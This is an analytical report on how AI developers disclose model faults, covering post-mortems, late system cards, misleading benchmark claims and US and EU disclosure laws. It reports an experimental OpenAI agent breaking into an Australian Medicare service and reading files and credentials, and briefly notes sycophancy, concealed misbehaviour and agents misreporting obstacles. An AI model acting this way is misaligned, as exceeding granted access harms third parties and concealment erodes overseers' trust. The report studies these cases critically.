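The developers explained technical causes much more fully than decisions. xAI quoted the exact instructions that had caused Grok's problems, and Anthropic described how its chips round numbers, but neither identified who had approved the changes. Only one account clearly identified a decision-maker, the US government. Among the other accounts, OpenAI's came closest, describing the choice it faced over GPT-4o and why it chose wrongly.

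There are some innocent reasons for leaving out who made a decision and why. Engineers often omit names from failure reports so that colleagues will admit mistakes, and a technical cause is easier to establish than the reasoning behind a decision. With a software bug, there may not have been much of a decision to explain. The omission matters more for the GPT-4o update and Fable's hidden limits, where someone weighed the arguments and chose wrongly. A developer could identify the committee or role responsible without exposing an individual employee.

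Developers' explanations have received almost no outside checks. The partial exception is Fable's suspension, after which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

In these cases, companies did not consistently admit bad rollouts faster than safety problems, though a bad rollout is presumably less embarrassing. The visibility of the fault seems to matter more. Altman acknowledged the problems with GPT-5 within a day and apologised for the Astra rollout within hours. xAI was similarly quick to acknowledge Grok's posts, doing so the same evening, and Anthropic apologised for Fable's hidden limits within about a day. The slowest response was to Claude's bugs, which were neither a rollout problem nor an obvious danger. Anyone can tell that they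 lack access to a model or that a chatbot is praising Hitler, but it takes data to establish that a model has become slightly worse for some users.

First explanations also tended to be thin or too kind to the developer. On 29 April 2025, three days before its post-mortem on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI published a shorter article, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It blamed too much focus on short-term feedback but did not mention the testers' doubts or the decision to overrule them. Willison called that article "relatively thin" and compared the later one to a good report on a service outage. Musk's first explanation for Grok emphasized users' prompts, but two days later xAI blamed its own instructions. In early September 2025, Anthropic wrote in a notice quoted by Willison that a bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic did not disclose until its post-mortem that the bug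 had affected 16% of those requests in the worst hour and almost a third of Claude Code users.

OpenAI replied to critics of GPT-6.2 that some reviewers had missed the model's late improvements. That is also a first explanation, so it deserves similar caution. A developer that doesn't yet know everything that went wrong can still commit to explaining it. On 12 September, Anthropic promised in *Model output quality* (2025), its status notice on the Claude bugs, to publish a technical post-mortem the following week. It did so five days later.

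## What do launch disclosures leave out, and why?

Developers usually publish a post-mortem because users noticed something wrong. If nobody outside the company notices a fault, the public depends on what the developer chooses to disclose. Sometimes a model has no system card on launch day. More often, the card omits some kind of test, or a launch post includes an accurate but misleading number.

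### Missing and late cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It justified the delay by calling the first version experimental. Despite that label, anyone could choose the version in the Gemini app within days, before the model card was published.

xAI took about twice as long with Grok 4. It launched the model on 9 July 2025, the day after its chatbot had praised Hitler on X, and published a model card on 20 August. Customers had an unusually good reason to want safety results that July, and reviewers and companies had mostly formed their opinions of the model by the time they could read any.

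OpenAI has released some models without their own system cards. It published none for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it wasn't a frontier model. In 2026, it released GPT-5.4 Pro alongside a card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. Pro versions do more parallel computing before answering, and OpenAI sells them for the hardest problems.

OpenAI explained its reasoning in the card for the next model, GPT-5.5. According to the technology blog 4o4-ai, the company generally relies on its results for the ordinary version, and evaluates Pro separately where the extra computing could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. This makes sense for many faults. If the ordinary version refuses a request for help with fraud, the Pro version probably will too. It's less convincing for dangerous capabilities, which OpenAI itself tests at the highest reasoning setting. A card could at least list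 which tests the company repeated on Pro.

More recently, OpenAI has often documented related models in an existing card. On 22 September 2026, it added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the GPT-6 Astra card. A week later it added another on "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. It also published an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra, which it lists on its system cards page. This is much better than no documentation, but a customer who wants to know about GPT-6 Sol has to think to look in the Astra card.

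### What three studies found missing

The *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov et al.) also measured how complete AI documentation was. It lists what documentation should contain and gives safety the most weight, with 45 of 100 points for safety evaluations and critical risks. For each item, a program searched the web for public documents. Three language models then independently rated the information as detailed, superficial or absent, and the majority rating counted. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3.

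Mamirov and colleagues found that xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers stayed below 60%. The biggest gap was in deception, where the 50 models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points, or about three quarters. They lost 62% of the points for hallucinations and 58% for child safety. In a separate sample of 100 model cards from Hugging Face, more than 90% covered the model's architecture and computing requirements, but only about 65% mentioned safety evaluations at all, often superficially.

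These scores measure only whether a document exists, not whether it is accurate or when it was published. A card published six weeks late gets full credit if the scoring program runs in the seventh week, which may be part of why xAI scored so well.

xAI did terribly in the 2025 edition of the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which Alexander Wan and colleagues published that December. It got 14 out of 100, level with Midjourney at the bottom of 13 companies, while IBM got 95. The Index covers much more than safety tests. It also includes where a company got its training data, how much computing it used and what happens once people use the model, and companies were most secretive about exactly these subjects. A company can therefore write a decent safety card and still be very opaque overall.

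The average score on the Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition had new indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, which may explain part of the fall. The drop therefore doesn't establish that a typical developer disclosed a third less than the year before, though there's no sign of improvement either.

Even a published score can be hard to use. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked whether each came with the settings needed to reproduce it, such as the prompt wording and maximum answer length. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.

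Reuel and colleagues found results from only one party for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so readers had nothing to compare them with. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of the cases. This doesn't mean half of all published scores are wrong, since the organisations may have used different settings, but nobody can tell without the missing information.

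### True results that mislead

When Meta launched Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, it advertised a score for one of the models, Maverick, that put it second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, as the small print on Meta's chart indicated. When LMArena added the version people could download, it came 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it tightened its own rules.

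*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested on the leaderboard before the launch. Private testing is a normal way to choose between variants, but publishing only the best score makes a developer look better through luck alone. If all 27 variants were equally good and each score contained random error, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high.

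OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 has a more innocent flaw, which is that the two scores cover different numbers of tasks. OpenAI reported that Astra led by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam. The current version of the benchmark has 122 tasks from 55 areas of work, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covers all 122, but Fable's covers only 113. The leaderboard had excluded the other nine because a fallback model took over from Fable.

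Excluding nine tasks from Fable's average probably didn't change which model came out ahead. Suppose, with invented scores, that Astra averaged 50 on its 122 tasks and Fable 44.5 on its 113. Including the nine missing tasks would have put Fable's average somewhere between 41.2, if it had scored zero on all of them, and 48.6, if it had got full marks, which is still behind Astra. The exclusion may even have helped Anthropic, because a customer whose task goes to the fallback model has to rely on that model's answer.

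The choice of settings could matter more, particularly for OpenAI's claim that Astra cost only 5% as much as Fable. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" setting and Fable at its maximum. Models often need a lot of extra computing to gain the last few points, so Fable might have scored nearly as well at a lower setting for much less money. A chart of score against cost at every setting would show whether that is true.

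At launch, OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The result depended on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages what the model remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms the score for a harness with memory features that OpenAI had designed. With the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare developers, the model's best score was 62.7%.

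| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's features, the model did better without reasoning than it did at full effort on the standard harness. OpenAI was entitled to publish this, because its users may well benefit from the same features, but the comparison with older models is a problem. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% on its scorecard, but estimated in a note that Sol would get about 30% with the newer harness. An improvement from 30% to 99.9% is still enormous, but some of the apparent gain over 7.8% came from the software around the model.

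Choosing which of a rival's results to show can have a similar effect. The software company Vellum relays a complaint that OpenAI's chart for a coding benchmark gave Claude Fable 5.1 only 67.4%, which made Astra's lead, at 74.1%, look bigger than the wider range of published results suggests. Two other rivals already had about 74% on the public leaderboard.

Readers can catch all of these problems without suspecting anyone of lying. They usually only need to check whether both models did the same tasks, with the same software, at comparable settings, and whether the version tested is the one on sale.

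### Three months of silence about Australia

The most serious recent omission concerned a break-in by an experimental OpenAI model. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing the model, which it never meant to release, without the full set of safeguards it uses in its products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the company's later explanation. One task was to find the government's spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figure, it gained non-public access to a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands there, read internal files and wrote some files of its own.

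OpenAI later found activity affecting three more agencies. At the Victorian Department of Health, its agents used an exposed access key. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, they tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded seems to have been public. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had accessed anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

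| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The model breaks into the Medicare statistics service |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
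| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the case public |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises to a parliamentary inquiry |

OpenAI therefore took nearly eight weeks to find the breach and another four to tell the agency. The first delay is easier to excuse. The company found the breach while searching billions of past training and test runs after the Hugging Face break-in, and might never have looked otherwise. That suggests its monitoring in June was weak, but it isn't concealment. The second delay is harder to excuse because by 12 August the company knew enough to write the incident down.

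The government caused some of the remaining delay. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. But OpenAI had made this delay more likely by writing to a generic inbox, which staff checked only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. OpenAI was already seeking to build data centres in Australia, so it could surely have found someone to telephone.

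The email also seems to have been too reassuring. According to Information Age, OpenAI wrote in it that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed personal information or credentials. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. OpenAI may have learned more in between, or meant different kinds of credentials. But whether credentials were taken is among the most urgent facts for a security team, because an intruder can use stolen credentials to get back in after the original vulnerability is fixed.

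Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, complained that OpenAI's report was late, incomplete and sent to the wrong place. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* relays his remarks from the Australian broadcaster ABC, along with government sources' preliminary view that OpenAI probably hadn't broken Australian law.

OpenAI apologized five days after Albanese had spoken, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). So the public heard of the incident from the prime minister, not from OpenAI. At the hearing, Kwon promised that OpenAI would in future notify those affected immediately and give them regular updates. The company was also extending its review of past tests back to November 2025. Kwon said the lesson was that "it is better to inform, even with partial information,"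 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, three weeks after it recorded the Australian incident and a week before it told the agency. Two days before the launch, OpenAI had promised to share more about its safety and security testing in the model's system card. The incident in Australia isn't mentioned in the card's overview or its sections on internal deployment and on obeying restrictions, where readers would most expect to find it. The change log has no entry adding it later in September. The section on internal deployment does cite the Hugging Face break-in as the reason for OpenAI's stricter controls on training and testing.

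Like the Hugging Face case, the Australian case was relevant to the card because it showed what OpenAI's agents might do during internal work. One reasonable defence of leaving it out is that the card is about Astra, and OpenAI describes the model that broke into the Medicare service as a separate experiment. Another is that it would have been irresponsible to publish details of a hole in a government website before the government could close it. But OpenAI could have written, without giving those details, that its review had found other affected organisations and that it was notifying them. It couldn't honestly have said on 3 September that it was notifying them, which is a good reason to think it should have contacted Australia in August.

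### Why silence should fail, and why it doesn't

Economists have argued that silence like this shouldn't last, at least if a company wants customers to think well of it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument, known as unravelling, in 1981. Suppose that every model has a true safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely, and that each developer knows its own. If nobody disclosed anything, customers would assume the average, 50. Every developer with a score above 50 would then gain by publishing it. Customers would notice that only developers below 50 had stayed silent, and would lower their estimate for those to 25. That would give developers between 25 and 50 a reason to publish, and the process would repeat until only the developer with the lowest score had nothing to gain from disclosure. Customers would then assume that any silent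 developer had the lowest possible score.

In 1985, Ronald Dye gave the classic explanation of why voluntary disclosure is often incomplete. Customers may not know whether a seller who says nothing has any evidence to hide. A developer that never ran a test has no result to publish and can't easily prove that. A developer with bad results can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one that never ran the test.

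How many developers can withhold a poor result depends on how common testing is. Let *p* be the probability that a developer has a test result, and let *x* be the lowest result it will publish. The developer publishes whenever its result is better than what customers would assume if it said nothing. At exactly *x*, it is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so *x* must equal the average safety of all the silent developers' models.

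Some of those developers have no result. They make up a share 1 − *p* of all developers, and their models average 50. The others are hiding a result below *x*. They make up a share *p* × *x*/100, and because all scores are equally likely, their models average *x*/2. This gives:

*x = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (x/100) × (x/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × (x/100)]*

Writing *t* for *x*/100 and multiplying out turns this into a quadratic equation:

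*p t² + 2(1 − p) t − (1 − p) = 0*

Its only positive solution gives the threshold:

*x = 100 × (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p*

| Probability that a developer has a result | It hides results below | Share of silent developers that are hiding one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9 | 90% |

With 100 developers and *p* at 0.5, for example, 50 have no result and about 21 hide one. The models of those 71 developers have an average score of about 41, so a developer with a score of 40 does better by not disclosing it. When *p* is 0.99, almost every developer has tested, and customers assume a score of 9 if a developer discloses nothing, so a developer with a score of 40 does better by disclosing it.

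Developers therefore find it harder to hide results when the public knows a test was run. If a government institute announces that it has tested a model for a particular risk, or a developer lists its tests in advance, customers know to ask for the results. This may also help explain why deception was the largest gap in Mamirov and colleagues' scores. Customers can assume that any big developer has tried to jailbreak its own model, but if a company publishes nothing on deception, they can't tell whether it found something bad or never looked.

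The model relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that developers care only about how safe customers think their product is, that disclosure costs nothing, and that developers can withhold a result but can't fake one. It also assumes that whether a developer has a result is unrelated to how safe its product is. In practice, a developer that expects an embarrassing result can decide not to run the test. A developer with a dozen results can publish only the best three, and customers who know that it tests a lot still don't know which results are missing.

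Customers also have to be suspicious enough of silence. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021), senders tended to reveal good information and withhold worse information. Many receivers trusted silence too much, unless they played repeatedly and saw how wrong they had been. People choosing a chatbot rarely get such feedback. Many will choose on price or quality anyway, in which case a developer has little to lose by staying silent about safety.

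### Trade secrets, attackers and haste

Disclosure has drawbacks, and some are good reasons to leave things out. Details of training data or methods, for example, can help competitors. But this concern justifies fewer omissions than developers sometimes suggest. Publishing the failure rate on a jailbreak test or the wording of a benchmark prompt reveals very little about how a company trained its model.

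The risk of helping attackers is a stronger reason to leave something out. A developer shouldn't publish a working jailbreak or the location of an open security hole. But it can usually still disclose that the problem exists, how serious it is and when it expects to fix it, and it can give the affected organisation the full details. In the Australian case, security was a reason both to keep the details out of a public card for a while and to tell Services Australia quickly.

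Haste probably explains many of the smaller gaps. Mamirov and colleagues note that good documentation takes dedicated staff and cooperation between engineers, safety researchers and communications teams, who tend to work separately. Companies that want to release quickly treat documentation as secondary. Developers also face several competing templates, and few outsiders can check whether they have filled one in properly. These problems can arise without anyone deciding to hide something. They would explain missing settings and late appendices fairly well, but not a four-week delay between recording a break-in and sending an email about it.

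### Do admissions invite lawsuits?

Lawyers have their own reason to advise silence, because American courts generally let the other side use a company's statements against it. Federal evidence rules keep plaintiffs from using a later repair as proof of negligence, so as not to discourage repairs, but courts often don't extend that protection to a company's report on what went wrong. A developer can therefore quietly fix a safeguard at little legal risk, while a post-mortem that admits to overruling a warning could be used as evidence against it. Florida's case against OpenAI makes this a practical worry, since the state can quote whatever the company has published about its models' faults.

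Silence also has legal risks. Plaintiffs can obtain internal emails, and a company looks worse if the emails show that it knew of a danger and kept quiet. OpenAI's correspondence about Medicare became public within eleven weeks without any lawsuit.

Hospitals have faced the same dilemma for decades, and the University of Michigan's health system provides the best-known evidence that disclosing errors needn't be ruinous. From 2001, it moved towards telling patients about medical errors, investigating them and offering compensation where it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compared its record before and after the full programme, using 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007.

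| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Lawsuits fell by about 65% (95% confidence interval: 42% to 78%), and monthly liability costs fell by about 59%. The flood of claims that some lawyers predicted clearly did not happen at this hospital system.

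But a before-and-after study can't show that the programme caused the fall. Malpractice claims were declining across Michigan in the later part of the period, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. The health system also employed its own doctors and ran its own insurance company, so it could admit fault and pay more easily than a hospital whose doctors each had a different insurer.

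A later, more cautious study by Kachalia and colleagues (2018) is more convincing. It compared trends at four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted similar programmes with trends at hospitals that hadn't. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs were more favourable at some of the four, other outcomes didn't change significantly, and none of the four did worse. These results are weaker than the Michigan figures suggest, but they're enough to cast doubt on the claim that admitting errors predictably increases liability.

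How far this applies to AI developers depends on who hears the admission. The hospitals spoke to a particular patient and could offer that patient money. Anyone can read a system card, including people who haven't yet thought of suing, and one fault can affect millions of users. A developer that admits a fault publicly and offers nothing is therefore doing something the hospitals didn't try. The nearest equivalent to their approach is to promptly and privately tell whoever was harmed, explain fully what happened and help repair the damage, as OpenAI could have done for Services Australia in August.

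## What must developers disclose, by law or by pledge?

Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful models to publish a report with each launch. New York and Illinois follow on 1 January 2027. The European Union's rules rely more on confidential reports to officials. These laws mainly address severe harm, so whether developers disclose more ordinary faults depends largely on their own promises.

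### What California requires

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It imposes additional duties only on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every covered developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to follow its own safety framework. A system card can serve as the report.

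A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

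A developer must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but doesn't have to publish their reports or let them check its summary of their work. OpenAI's one-paragraph summary of METR's work on GPT-5.6 probably meets this requirement, even though it doesn't mention that the model concealed misbehaviour.

Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was in good faith and reasonable at the time. This ban presumably also covers launch posts and executives' comments, since it isn't limited to formal reports.

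Some information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The public can't get these reports through records requests. The office will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents every year, starting in 2027.

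Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. A California Legislature analysis lists late changes that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the internal-use assessments confidential. The July 2025 version would also have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the enacted law does not require them.

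### How the other laws compare

| Law | Who is covered | Public at launch | Officials only | Incident deadline | Maximum penalty | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Basic facts; large developers add risk results and the role of outside evaluators | Incident reports and internal-use risk summaries | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Yes |
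| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours as above | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation, for large developers only | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, with machine-readable risk summaries | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours as above | As in New York | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Outside verifiers and auditors | No launch report | No incident reports | None | None for developers' launch reports | No |
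| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Providers of models with "systemic risk", usually above 10²⁵ operations | A summary of training data; a summary of the risk report only where needed | The full risk report and incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows SB 53, but the 72-hour period starts once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't wait until its investigation is finished. A new office in the state's financial regulator can also add publication requirements by regulation, such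 as for information after an incident, so New York's rules could become stricter without a new statute.

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows the rules on frameworks and launch reports. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted material. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days, and even state officials are generally entitled only to that version.

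Lawyers disagree about when launch reports become compulsory in Illinois. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, gives 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) applies that date only to the framework and the audits, which fits the law's text better. But the risk summaries in launch reports cover assessments made under a framework that isn't required until 2028, so a 2027 report might legally contain little beyond the basics. This probably won't matter much in practice, because California already requires the same companies to publish the summaries.

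California's two newer laws, both signed on 9 September 2026, prepare for more outside checking but don't require developers to hire a verifier or auditor. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of independent verification organisations and takes effect on 1 January, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

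The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. The Safety and Security chapter of the accompanying Code of Practice explains how companies can meet the Act's duties for the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though it must still comply with the Act.

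Companies that follow the chapter send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on a model's risks, normally before the model reaches the European market. They include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts this with California, where the launch report is public. Californian readers may therefore learn considerably less than European officials but more than European users. The EU's fines are also far larger. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

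### Would any of these laws have revealed the Medicare break-in?

The GPT-6 Astra system card doesn't appear to mention the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI had recorded by 12 August 2026, three weeks before the launch. SB 53 was already in force but probably didn't require OpenAI to include the incident, because the launch report covers catastrophic risks from the model being launched, and a different model carried out the break-in.

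The break-in probably wasn't a critical safety incident either. That term covers death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, and harm on the catastrophic scale. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Reading a government agency's files without permission is none of these, unless the model also deceived OpenAI in that way. If the duty had applied, the 15-day deadline, counted from 12 August, would have been 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia.

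OpenAI might have had to cover the episode in a confidential summary of risks from internal use, but that would have gone to Californian officials. A case under the ban on misleading statements would be hard to make. The card cites the Hugging Face break-in as the reason for stricter controls, and a reader could have assumed that this was the only serious incident. California would have to show that this impression was materially misleading about catastrophic risk, while OpenAI could argue that discussing an open security hole would have been irresponsible.

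The New York and Illinois laws would have made little difference, even if they had been in force. Their deadline would have been 15 August, but they define a critical safety incident in the same way. An Illinois auditor might have found internal records of the break-in, but the audit doesn't cover the law's section on incident reporting. SB 813 and AB 1405 would have mattered only if OpenAI had chosen to hire a verifier or auditor.

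The EU's code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but it may not have applied to this incident. The victim was in Australia, the harm may not have been serious enough under the Act, and OpenAI never meant to sell the model. Even if the duty had applied, the AI Office would have received the report in confidence.

None of these laws would clearly have required OpenAI to disclose the incident in the card or to warn the agency whose systems its model had entered. OpenAI's promise to the Australian parliament, to notify affected organisations immediately, goes further than any of these laws.

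### Faults that the laws miss

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that all three state laws focus on the most severe potential harms. A chatbot whose flattery leads millions of people to make slightly worse decisions wouldn't meet the threshold, because no single incident harms 50 people. A model that often claims to have finished its work when it hasn't wouldn't meet it either. OpenAI's admission that GPT-6.2 more often leaves out known obstacles was therefore probably voluntary. A bad rollout, such as the sudden removal of GPT-4o in August 2025, is even further from what these laws cover.

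The EU's incident rules are somewhat broader. Companies that follow the code must report, within 15 days, serious harm to even one person's physical or mental health. If a European became seriously ill after a flattering chatbot encouraged them to stop taking medication, the developer might have to report the incident, but it still wouldn't have to publish a sycophancy score at launch.

Developers also have some discretion over which updates need a new report. California requires one for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. This discretion makes sense for minor fixes but is less reassuring for updates like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

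### Enforcement so far

The first prominent complaint under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own Preparedness Framework when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as High capability in cybersecurity. The framework required such models to have safeguards against deception, sabotage of safety research and similar misbehaviour, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the potential violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

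OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but admitted the wording was "ambiguous", Fortune reported. In the model's safety report, OpenAI had said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to act autonomously over long periods. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rules before releasing the model.

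This dispute exposes a weakness in SB 53. The law requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one. If the explanation in the safety report only clarified the existing rule, OpenAI probably complied. If it materially changed the rule, OpenAI had to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI may have always intended this reading, but a company interpreting its own ambiguous safety rules at launch has an obvious interest in reading them leniently.

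The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties, so the Midas Project can't sue for them. The penalty section, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also covers only large developers, so smaller ones face no fine under this law for ignoring their disclosure duties.

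Employees may be the best source of evidence for future cases. SB 53 bans retaliation against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a specific, substantial danger from catastrophic risk. They can sue over retaliation themselves. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring might have been protected, depending on their jobs and how serious they thought the danger was. Contractors wouldn't be protected, because legislators removed them from the bill.

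State officials have also acted outside the new AI laws. After the Hugging Face break-in, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Florida has sued the company, accusing it of deceptive practices, including hiding serious risks, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

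On 30 September 2026, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed an inquiry into several AI developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The inquiry isn't a finding that anyone broke the law. The FTC can act against misleading claims about any product feature, so its powers could cover the ordinary faults that SB 53 does not, but they don't require developers to publish safety reports.

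### What developers have promised

Developers sometimes promise more in their own frameworks than the law requires. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised that for major launches it would publish the scope of its testing, the results for each tracked risk and its reasoning for releasing the model. SB 53 doesn't directly require developers to publish that reasoning. But if a company includes such a promise in the framework it publishes under SB 53, it can violate the law by breaking that promise.

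This gives companies a reason to separate their promises from their legal duties. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. That's a reasonable way to keep experimenting with policy, but it means California may not be able to enforce the more ambitious promises.

Purely voluntary pledges are even harder to enforce. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including Google promised to publish safety frameworks and explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks. After Google was late to publish its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking that promise, but they had no power to fine it.

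Raters have found that companies keep such promises unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, was 17%. This low score may partly reflect secrecy, since a company can have excellent security and say little about it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave no company an overall grade above C+ in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, which covers much besides transparency.

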